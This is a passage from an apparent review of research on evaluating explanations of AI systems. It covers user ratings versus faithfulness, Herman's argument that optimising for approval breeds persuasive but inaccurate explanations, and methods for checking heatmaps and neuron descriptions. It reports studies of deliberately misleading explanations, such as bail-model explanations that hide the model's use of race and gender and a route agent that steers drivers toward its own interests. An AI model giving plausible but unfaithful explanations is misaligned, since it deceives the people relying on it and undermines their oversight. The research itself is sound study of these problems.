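In these experiments, ratings did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that ratings can also favour the less useful explanation. Participants looked at photographs of meals with help from a simulated AI, which judged whether fat exceeded a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its judgements with four photographs of similar meals for half the meals, and with a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

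In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In a second, 102 other people made their own decision about the meal, and 65 of them saw the AI's advice with explanations.

| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Making the decision: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
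| Making the decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to make decisions preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and called it more helpful, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. Repeats of both experiments gave the same main results.

The reversal between the tasks is another problem with relying on ratings. The explanations were almost identical in the two experiments, yet most people preferred the similar meals in one and the ingredient list in the other, so preference did not depend on the explanation alone. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort is the reason. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they favour the kind that is easier to process. When they are making their own decision, they can skip a demanding explanation and accept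 the advice, and may even take the explanation's difficulty as a sign of competence.

People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its advice, and they also made better decisions, with 74 per cent correct against 68. Their ratings were a reasonable guide to whether the explanations helped, but a poor guide to which kind was better at exposing errors, which is what developers need to know when choosing between two designs.

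### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, long before explainable AI became popular, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described people's tendency to overrate their own understanding, which they named the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked students to rate how well they understood everyday devices, write out in detail how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain the devices had shown the students how much they didn't understand.

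The illusion affects knowledge of how causes fit together, and researchers have not found it for plain facts or procedures. It is therefore especially relevant to explanations of AI, which usually describe causes. A person who recognises every feature highlighted in a heatmap may mistake that familiarity for knowledge of how the model combines those features, so the heatmap can feel more informative than it is. Michael Chromik and colleagues found such an illusion among people who had seen explanations of individual decisions. They rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on how the system worked.

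*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found a similar fall and helped to show its cause. It reports 19 studies, each with 50 people, on four methods for explaining image classifiers. On a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 after reading about it and 3.8 after using it, so practice alone had not corrected their impression. The average dropped to 3.5 after they saw their scores.

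These studies mainly tested whether explanations help people recognise a classifier's mistakes. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for a single prediction, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The researchers left out the category names so participants could not rely on their own knowledge. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to parts of earlier pictures.

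| Method and type of photograph | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM, general objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, general objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, compared with about 71 per cent of those for correct predictions. Their impressions were therefore related to whether a prediction was correct, but far too weakly to rely on. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation, they succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent.

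Kim and colleagues attribute the high rate of belief to confirmation bias. Part of it may instead be a habit of answering yes, which the study could not rule out because it had no comparison group without explanations. The result is also more about the classifier's accuracy than the explanation's. A heatmap for a wrong prediction may still be faithful, and the mistake is to treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the prediction is correct.

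### Reading too much into an accurate explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from explanations that are completely faithful. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predicted the risk of a disease. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it did not, answering true, false or "cannot infer".

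The easiest explanation to understand was a plot of how the prediction changed with two of the patient's measurements, which 85 per cent of participants read correctly. The figure was 68 per cent for a chart ranking features by their overall importance, 53 per cent for a counterfactual and 50 per cent for a display of the whole model. Participants also rated the plot and the chart as easier to understand than the other two, so their ratings of ease matched how well they read the explanations.

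The same participants were poor at recognising what the explanations left out. Many assumed the two measurements in the plot were the most important ones, although the plot did not show importance. Many also thought the chart of overall importance showed whether a feature had raised or lowered one patient's risk. Similarly, if a bank's chart ranked payment history as the most important feature overall, a loan applicant with a clean record might blame that record for a refusal, when it had counted in their favour.

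Counterfactuals did best on this measure, but even with them, only 39 per cent of participants recognised that the statement went beyond the explanation. With the importance chart and the display of the whole model, people who over-interpreted the explanation were significantly more confident than those who saw its limits. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, and their confidence would count as a success in a satisfaction score.

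Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to misread. The display of the whole model was hard to understand, yet participants over-interpreted it about as often as the plot and the chart, with no significant difference. Some participants may also have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer". They chose it fewer than two times on average, although it was the right answer to four of the eight questions. A safer conclusion is that a high rating for clarity does not show that people know what they cannot infer from an explanation.

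### When ratings do carry information

Several studies found that people reject bad explanations when the faults are visible. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or did not. Participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations were less meaningful. In a later experiment with a system that recognises activities in videos, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) found that people given inaccurate explanations performed worse and agreed with the system less often than people given accurate explanations or none.

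In the experiment in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust people reported, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. People did not trust a very inaccurate classifier, whatever explanation came with it. In a thesis on the same question, Papenmeier reports that nonsensical explanations can harm trust, and that the trust people reported did not match the trust they showed in their behaviour. The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study were also not fooled by nonsensical explanations.

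These results are a good reason to doubt that users will accept anything presented as an explanation. But people in these studies could often see that something was wrong without knowing how the system worked. Nourani and colleagues varied plausibility, which is whether an explanation makes sense to humans. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, like the heatmap that highlighted the road instead of the car.

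Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful should be harder to reject, but they do not always persuade people. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call these "bogus explanations" in *My, my, how can I resist you?* and tested them by asking people whether a song had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to stick with their own intuition. Plausibility may matter less when people already have a strong opinion about the answer.

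Ratings were also more informative when people could see how well they were doing. In the pension experiment, participants saw the size of their error after every answer, including during the test. Those with smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice session (correlation with error −0.39) and to the power of the agent's explanations (−0.32). Shymanski and colleagues point out that these ratings followed participants' performance more closely than the kind of explanation they had received. Someone who did well after reading empty explanations might therefore credit the explanations.

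Feedback alone is not enough to make users' ratings follow the quality of an explanation. All of Baer and colleagues' participants received feedback during practice, but the researchers could still learn little from their ratings except when the heatmaps were fully correct. Feedback is also scarce outside experiments. For example, a refused loan applicant usually has no result to check the bank's explanation against.

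## Whether optimising for acceptance produces persuasive but inaccurate explanations

If users' ratings follow quality only loosely, they do limited harm as long as researchers only record them. They can do more harm once people use them to decide which explanation method to publish, copy or build into a product. Goodhart's law is a general warning about such decisions: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For explanations, the worry is that methods chosen for users' approval will become more convincing and less faithful.

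### Herman's argument

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), a short position paper, argues that optimising explanations for user acceptance can make them persuasive but inaccurate. It distinguishes *descriptive explanations*, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from *persuasive explanations*, which give up some of that faithfulness to suit the user.

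"Persuasive" is not an accusation here, because ordinary simplification counts. Suppose an algorithm imitates a model with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, that is 40 levels deep. Nobody can read it, so a researcher cuts off everything below the tenth level. The shorter tree is a persuasive explanation in Herman's sense, and probably a sensible one. Herman's concern is that researchers will lose control over how much faithfulness they trade away. The argument runs as follows:

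1. Users understand and trust a model more when it matches what they already expect.
2. User studies therefore give higher marks to explanations that fit users' expectations. When those expectations are wrong, an explanation can gain marks by agreeing with the mistake.
3. Researchers publish the methods that score best, and the rest disappear from view.
4. Other researchers build on the published methods and copy whatever won approval, perhaps without knowing which features did so.
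5. After many rounds, methods fit human biases so closely that the field can no longer produce purely descriptive explanations.

Nobody in this account intends to deceive, and each researcher can honestly report an improvement. Herman adds that fields such as machine translation also rely on human judges but can tolerate the bias better, because success there means matching human performance, whereas an explanation is supposed to match a model.

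Herman collected no data, and the argument holds only if users' expectations predict their trust or comprehension. *Sensible AI* (2022) supports that premise. It draws on Karl Weick's work on how people make sense of events to argue that people look for a good story more than an accurate one. It gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist who accepts a plausible reading of a heatmap and never notices that the model relies on a spurious pattern. However, the people who judged Eurovision songs in Spillner and colleagues' study often resisted plausible but false explanations.

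The third step is more doubtful. User studies can't determine which methods get published if few researchers run them, and Suh and colleagues' count suggests that few do.

Researchers can select for plausibility without consulting any users. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), many computed measures score an explanation by its agreement with prior knowledge, which has nothing to do with the model. A common one is the overlap between a heatmap and a hand-drawn outline of the object. A developer who picks the method with the best overlap favours explanations that look right to people, much as one who relies on a user study would.

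### A penalty for contradicting the user

Herman suggested writing users' expectations into the formula that a method minimises, so that designers could see and control their influence. The proposed term uses *user conviction*, *C*, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation:

*C* × Σ (user's expected output − explanation's predicted output)²

The sum runs over all the cases considered. By itself, this term is smallest when the explanation simply repeats what the user believes. A method would also need a penalty for departing from the model. Herman's paper does not write out the combined formula, but a simple version for one case illustrates the trade-off:

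(*f* − *g*)² + *C*(*u* − *g*)²

Here *f* is the model's output, *u* is what the user expects and *g* is the output that the explanation implies. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which means −2(*f* − *g*) − 2*C*(*u* − *g*) = 0. Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*f* + *Cu*) ÷ (1 + *C*)

Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.9, while the loan officer expects 0.3. When *C* is 1, the best-scoring explanation implies a risk of (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.6, which matches neither estimate. When *C* is 0.5, it implies 0.7. It matches the model's 0.9 only when *C* is 0.

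Since Herman caps *C* at 1, the explanation can move at most halfway towards what the user expects. That may still reverse the apparent decision. If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.5 and the officer expects 0.05, the explanation implies a risk of 0.475, so it describes a model that would have approved the loan.

The size of the shift is *C*|*f* − *u*| ÷ (1 + *C*), so it grows with the difference between the model's output and what the user expects. If the two match, the penalty does no harm. The explanation is least faithful when the output surprises the user, which is when the user most needs to know what actually produced it.

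In the drift that Herman describes, *C* in effect rises a little each time a new method wins on user approval, without anyone setting it. Writing the term down would let designers choose its value, but Herman admits that recording what users know takes considerable resources and is never complete, and that any bias missing from the formula would continue to act unnoticed.

### When choosing by approval lowers faithfulness

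Choosing explanations by approval does not have to make them less faithful. A simple model shows why, though its weights are invented for illustration. Suppose that

acceptance = 0.3 × faithfulness + 1 × persuasiveness

where persuasiveness means everything other than faithfulness that wins users over, such as fluent wording or agreement with their beliefs. Both qualities are standardised, so the average explanation scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and both follow a bell curve. A researcher tests 21 explanations and keeps the one with the highest acceptance.

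The best of 21 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.89 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation between faithfulness and acceptance gives the winner's average faithfulness:

1.89 × (0.3 + ρ) ÷ √(1.09 + 0.6ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between faithfulness and persuasiveness.

| Correlation between faithfulness and persuasiveness | Winner's average faithfulness | Winner's average persuasiveness |
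|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.28 | +1.84 |
| 0 | +0.54 | +1.81 |
| −0.3 | 0 | +1.80 |
| −0.5 | −0.43 | +1.81 |

If the two qualities are unrelated, the winning explanation is more faithful than average, because users give a little weight to faithfulness. Selection lowers faithfulness only when the correlation is below −0.3, the negative of that weight. If users could not detect faithfulness, the weight would be 0 and any negative correlation would make selection lower faithfulness.

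Even when choosing by approval does no harm, it improves faithfulness less than choosing by faithfulness itself. A researcher who could measure faithfulness directly and chose by it would get an average of +1.89. When the qualities are unrelated, choosing by approval achieves less than a third of this gain.

The argument therefore depends on whether faithful explanations tend to be persuasive. A faithful explanation will look sensible when the model relies on sensible features, which strengthens the correlation between faithfulness and persuasiveness. But if a model recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful heatmap looks wrong and an unfaithful one may look right. Choosing explanations by user approval is thus most likely to favour unfaithful ones when the model has a fault that someone needs to find.

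Studies that compare existing methods mostly find a positive relationship between faithfulness and plausibility. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) applied six feature-attribution methods to models that classified film reviews, user requests and news topics. Shapley values and LIME generally had the best faithfulness scores. On the film reviews and user requests, they also shared more than 60 per cent of their four most important words with a ranking by GPT-4, but the full rankings agreed only weakly. The study used GPT-4 in place of human experts because it had agreed with one researcher, so these results are indirect evidence about what people would approve.

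The evidence on written explanations is mixed. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness, again with a language model judging plausibility, but urged caution because the sample was small. In *LExT* (2025), which tested language models on medical questions, Llama and Gemma did well on both qualities, but BioMistral's explanations were highly plausible and much less faithful. The two qualities also diverged in DeYoung and colleagues' comparison of attention weights and LIME on film reviews.

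None of this suggests a general correlation below −0.3. But these comparisons mostly involve explanations that nobody had tuned for users' approval. Once designers add features purely because users like them, the correlation may be different among the resulting explanations.

The assumption that errors follow a bell curve also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme errors are common enough, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so pushing the measure higher makes results on the true goal worse. This might happen with explanations if a few styles were extraordinarily persuasive for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

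### Explanations that promoted recommendations

In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues ranked 21 styles of explanation for film recommendations by how well they promoted the films, which they measured by asking people how likely they would be to see each one. The highest-ranked explanation was a histogram of ratings from people with similar tastes.

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney objected in 2005 that a recommender should help people judge whether they will like an item rather than promote it. They had 34 people evaluate 53 recommendations, rating each item first from its explanation and again after learning about the item itself. The explanation style that had ranked first in the earlier comparison inflated the first ratings by an average of 0.74 points. Those ratings also did not correlate with the later ones (*r* = −0.02), so people who saw this style could not tell which items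 they would like. With no more than 53 pairs of ratings, the correlation has a margin of error of at least ±0.27, so a weak relationship remains possible.

The style that was best at promoting items was therefore poor at informing people about them. But the inaccuracy was about the *item*, and a histogram of similar people's ratings can still be a faithful account of a recommender that works from those ratings. The case supports Herman's general suspicion of approval, but it does not show that approval selects for unfaithful explanations.

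*Do Social Explanations Work?* (Sharma and Cosley, 2013) reports a similar gap in a larger study. The researchers showed 237 people musicians they did not know, each with a line of information from Facebook such as "7 of your friends like this". Participants rated how likely they were to check out each musician on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 2.08 when the line named a random friend and 2.71 when it named a close friend and gave a count of others. At least three days later, 175 of the participants listened to songs by some of the musicians, without the explanations. Their ratings no longer differed by explanation style, and their earlier ratings correlated little with how much they liked the music.

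The friends' names and counts were real, so the explanations influenced people without containing anything false. The influence was modest, and participants' own expectations about the music mattered more. Naming a friend with incompatible tastes could make them less interested in the music.

Personalising explanations can produce the same conflict. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) describes four user studies by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff in which mentioning features a user cared about increased satisfaction, sometimes only modestly. In one study, it also made the explanations significantly less helpful for making good choices.

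Approval and faithfulness can also rise together if designers optimise for something other than acceptance. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) presents RecPIE, a system that adjusts its explanations to make the recommender's predictions more accurate. Users preferred its explanations in 58 to 64 per cent of comparisons, although it was not tuned to please them. The explanations also matched or exceeded the alternatives on faithfulness. An explanation can't improve a prediction just by sounding agreeable, so this target is less likely to reward explanations that are persuasive but inaccurate.

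### The explanation effect

Some of an explanation's influence comes from the mere act of explaining. Psychologists have found that people become more confident in a claim after explaining why it might be true, a result called the *explanation effect*. In one experiment, people who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters came to believe more strongly that they do.

Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. On this account, the assumption shapes how they see the problem, how they judge evidence and what further information they look for. They pay less attention to alternatives, and some of their added confidence in the claim remains afterwards.

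People who only receive an explanation are affected too. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, confirmed this in five experiments and examined the explainer's role. Giving an explanation made the explainer seem more reliable, which increased people's confidence in the claim. In the last experiment, an explanation increased confidence significantly more when it came from an unreliable explainer than from a reliable one.

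If the same holds for AI systems, explanations will increase acceptance of advice most when people have good reason to doubt the system. A loan officer who distrusts the bank's model might still become more confident that an applicant is a bad risk after reading the model's explanation. This may be reasonable, since a claim supported by a sound mechanism is more likely to be true than a bare assertion. But the officer can't tell whether the model used the stated reason in its calculation.

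The explanation effect favours explained advice over unexplained advice, but it does not favour inaccurate explanations over accurate ones. It is therefore a better reason to expect overreliance than to expect the drift Herman describes.

### Explanations designed to mislead

Some researchers have deliberately built misleading explanations to test how well they work. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, did so for bail decisions, in which a judge determines whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail.

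Lakkaraju and Bastani began by asking 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model ought to use. The students most wanted it to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and all of them rejected race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it directly to some students and test whether people would trust it if they knew how it worked.

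For other students, a program searched for a different set of rules that would imitate the model's predictions, favouring rules that were simple and agreed with the model. Depending on the version, the researchers could also ban the unwanted facts and reward rules that included the wanted ones, which in effect optimised for acceptance. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

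| What students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both unwanted and wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are uncertain, but a gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The students' written comments confirmed that their answers depended mostly on whether race and gender were included. Leaving them out raised trust to 70 per cent, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

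The misleading explanations could match the model's predictions so closely because other facts about a defendant are correlated with the forbidden ones, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. Requiring this match is therefore not enough to protect users when a designer optimises for their trust.

In a small follow-up, six other students could question the explanation system, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that questioning works, but the result suggests that the deception depended on controlling what the students saw.

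Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested deception using explanations based on Miller's findings about what people like. Fifty participants chose routes on maps that showed the travel time for each option. An AI agent then recommended a route that served its own interests and was typically longer, and participants chose again. The researchers compare this to a shopkeeper paying for a navigation system that sends drivers past the shop.

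| Agent's explanation | How often people switched route | Participants who chose to install it |
|---|---|---|
| Long, truthful discussion of distance, traffic signals and so on | Over 43% | 40% |
| Comparison with only the worse routes | Over 43% | 38% |
| General formulas about speed and distance | 15% | 6% |
| Flattery about the participant's good taste | 18% | 4% |

Masters and colleagues report that 88 per cent of participants changed their minds at least once. This figure includes people who switched on only a single map, so the rates for individual choices are more informative. Another agent, which ranked the routes by speed in a plain table and gave no explicit explanation, persuaded people only 10.7 per cent of the time. It also differed from the other agents in other ways, so the study can't show how much of the lower rate came from removing the explanation.

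The most popular agent overwhelmed participants with accurate but useless information, and 40 per cent of them wanted that agent in their cars. Flattery failed to win acceptance, which suggests that sounding friendly isn't enough. Like the recommender studies, this study measured whether people made poor choices, not whether the explanations described a model faithfully.

### Misleading people by accident

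Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends them to. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) distinguishes *dark patterns*, which designers create to trick users, from *explainability pitfalls*, which are harmful effects that designers did not intend or foresee.

In their example, participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of lava and rolling boulders. The robots behaved identically but gave different explanations. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was. Participants did not know what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to. The researchers had included the numbers in good faith as a contrast to explanations in words, and did not expect anyone to be impressed.

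People with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but rated it as more intelligent, because they associated numbers with logical thinking. Some expected to be able to act on the numbers later. People without such a background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers. A company that looked only at these impressions might decide to show customers more unlabelled numbers. If it did so knowing why the numbers impressed people, the pitfall would become a dark pattern.

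In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if designers make plausibility a goal of an AI system, the system's incentives no longer match those of its user, who wants to know how it reached its output. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue in itself. A developer who drops race from an explanation because users complain about it could end up with the same rules as Lakkaraju and Bastani, who dropped it to mislead users.

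### Direct evidence of drift

The deception studies show that explanations optimised for trust can hide what a model does, but they don't show that ordinary research unintentionally moves towards such explanations. Testing that claim would require following successive generations of explanation methods and checking whether the widely adopted ones scored higher on approval and lower on faithfulness. There is almost no direct evidence of this kind.

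Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, come closest, although they studied individual models in training rather than a research field. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and asked image classifiers to identify the garment. They also gave the classifiers shortcuts. In one version, a coloured square in the corner indicated the right answer in up to 95 per cent of the training images, so a classifier could do well by relying on the square instead of the clothes.

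The researchers tried to correct this by training the classifiers to minimise

prediction error + λ × mismatch between the explanation and the human answer

The "human answer" was the outline of the garment, which a person would expect the heatmap to highlight. The formula resembles the illustrative version of Herman's, with λ in place of *C*, except that training can also change the model. Ideally, the classifier would learn to use the garment, and its heatmaps would become both more plausible and more accurate.

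The heatmaps became more plausible. The two forms of training that acted directly on the explanation raised the share of the heatmap on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But on images where the shortcut no longer indicated the correct answer, average accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points. Training the classifier on pictures showing only the garment, without acting on the explanations, improved it by up to 4.8 points.

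More plausible heatmaps were not reliably more faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness with a test similar to deletion, and scores rose in some settings and fell in others. When they combined all their training methods in one of the cases with a coloured square, the classifier relied more on the garment and its heatmaps highlighted the garment much more, but the heatmaps became less faithful. They suggest that training had changed the heatmaps more than the classifier, so the heatmaps no longer showed how much the classifier still depended on the square. The original heatmaps looked wrong because they highlighted the square, but they were accurate.

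This is good evidence that making explanations look right does not make them faithful, but weaker evidence that it makes them *less* faithful. Training the explanations sometimes improved their faithfulness, and some of the clearest drops in faithfulness came from the garment-only training, which never adjusted the explanations. No users took part, so the outline was used as a proxy for their approval. The researchers also chose the λ that gave the best accuracy without the shortcut, and a developer who chose it to please users might get different results.

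Developers of language models already optimise for human approval on a large scale, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this amounts to optimising for plausibility. Optimising for a faithfulness metric instead might not solve the problem, because *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found simple ways to get near-perfect scores on such metrics without improving the explanations.

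## Whether experts and faithfulness metrics are better judges

Researchers who distrust users' approval usually propose using the judgement of people who understand AI, or a computed score, instead. Both deserve the same scrutiny as users' approval before anyone prefers them.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find problems. They trained models to predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and hid faults in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the predictions jump at that age. Eleven machine learning practitioners at a large technology company then explored a model with one of two popular tools. One was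 SHAP. The other draws a curve for each feature of a generalised additive model, a type of model simple enough to need no separate explanation.

Only four of the eleven participants questioned the jump at 38, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three names. Across the four faults in the data, participants caught 11 of a possible 44, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

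Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the tools' real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model as equally ready for deployment. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness above the neutral point. When asked what the score on the chart for a single prediction represented, 5.6 per cent answered accurately and more than half did not understand it at all.

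People who had used machine learning for longer were somewhat better at reading the charts and less willing to deploy the model, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. People's confidence in their understanding had a correlation of 0.49 with how accurately they read the charts, making it a better guide here than in Baer and colleagues' experiment. But reading which feature a chart ranks third is easier than noticing that the ranking is false. The survey also accepted anyone who rated their own experience at 3 or more out of 7, so it is weak evidence about the most skilled practitioners.

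Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited more specialised experts, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Each expert saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. The five experts who also saw GradCAM heatmaps were correct 68 per cent of the time, and the six who instead saw three similar training pictures were correct 77 per cent of the time. Lay participants scored 73 per cent with heatmaps and 76 per cent with similar pictures. Eleven experts are too few to show that expertise makes no difference, but there is no sign here that knowing how a heatmap works helps people catch errors with it.

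### AI students and unlabelled numbers

A background in AI can make an uninformative explanation more attractive. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) report detailed results from the experiment with three robots crossing a lava field. They compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 people of similar age and education who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. One robot gave reasons in sentences, one only announced its next move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

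Both groups read too much into the numbers, but the AI students did so more. Their odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were about 2.15 times those of the other group. A small minority of the AI students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number. Many others expected to use the numbers for debugging, although the numbers could not show why one action had a higher number than another.

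The robot that gave reasons was the most popular overall. Ehsan and colleagues had generated its sentences with a translation program, aiming for plausible reasons like those a person might give while thinking aloud. On all five questions, the AI students ranked it above the robot that announced its moves, while the other group clearly did so only on friendliness. It was sensible to prefer the only robot that gave reasons, but this was a preference for plausibility. Third-year students are not practising engineers, so the result is better evidence of how an AI education affects first impressions than of professional judgement.

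### Scrambling the model's weights

Developers often check a heatmap by looking at it, and accept it if it highlights the right object. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* how unreliable this can be. Their randomisation test has three steps:

1. Produce a heatmap for a picture with a trained image classifier.
2. Replace the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers, then those in the layer before it, and so on until the whole network is scrambled.
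3. Produce a new heatmap at each stage and measure how similar it is to the original.

Scrambling a classifier's layers destroys what it learned, so a heatmap that describes how it classifies images should change. GradCAM heatmaps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers. Heatmaps from these two guided methods trace outlines in the picture, much as an edge-detection program would without any classifier. An expert who saw the crisp outline of a bird could easily conclude that the classifier had relied on the bird.

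The test can identify a bad method but can't show that a method is good, because a heatmap may change with the weights and still highlight the wrong features. *Saliency Cards* (2022) groups it with other tests of sensitivity to the model, such as whether similar models produce consistent heatmaps. Passing the test also doesn't make a heatmap useful. Nguyen and colleagues also gave some lay participants heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph without using the classifier. Those participants judged the classifier's labels correctly 72.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent with GradCAM and 72.4 per cent with no heatmap.

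### Descriptions of a network's internal features

Specialists face a similar problem when they try to work out what a language model's individual neurons respond to, or what its *features* represent. Features are patterns that a second network extracts from the activity of many neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods for interpreting both. Researchers typically collect the passages of text that activate a neuron most strongly and give them to another language model, which writes a short description such as "legal clauses". People then read strongly activating passages and rate whether the description is a correct and plausible summary.

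These ratings depend on a small selection of examples. Suppose a neuron's twenty strongest responses all come from contracts, but it also responds less strongly to recipes and football scores. A careful expert shown only those twenty could give the label "legal clauses" full marks, even though it describes the neuron poorly. Neurons often respond to unrelated things. Even a complete list of what activates a neuron would not show how it affects the model's output. The expert is therefore judging plausibility, much like an ordinary user with a heatmap, although the material is more technical.

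The same descriptions do less well in computed tests. Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict, from a description alone, how strongly a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL would respond to each piece of a text. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Feldhus and Kopf warn that even a high score may reflect GPT-4's skill at matching patterns. In *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues found that features from language models with random weights received descriptions that scored about as well as those from trained models. Like Adebayo and colleagues' unchanged heatmaps, this result raises doubt about whether the explanations reflect what a model has learned.

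Feldhus and Kopf consider tests that intervene on the model the most rigorous. In these tests, a researcher activates a feature and checks whether the change in output fits the feature's description, for instance whether legal vocabulary becomes more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked human judges whether a feature's effect on the output matched its description. This makes better use of human judgement, because the judges see how changing the model affects its output.

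### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

A fluent sentence or a crisp outline does not by itself raise an explanation's score on a faithfulness metric. But these metrics can conflict, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency sometimes do. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to three choices in a metric's design.

The designer of a faithfulness metric has to decide what the explanation claims. A score of −0.12 for income could mean that removing income would change the output by that amount, or only that income mattered more than card debt. The designer must also decide which comparisons test the claim, such as removing one feature or several, and what to replace them with. The last choice is how to combine the results, for example by averaging the changes in output or by measuring how closely they correlate with the attribution.

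Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which three metrics each favour a different explanation. An imaginary model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features, and removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Two of the metrics are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, applied to the two features that each explanation ranks highest. The third, *infidelity*, treats the attribution as a set of predictions and measures their error:

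infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

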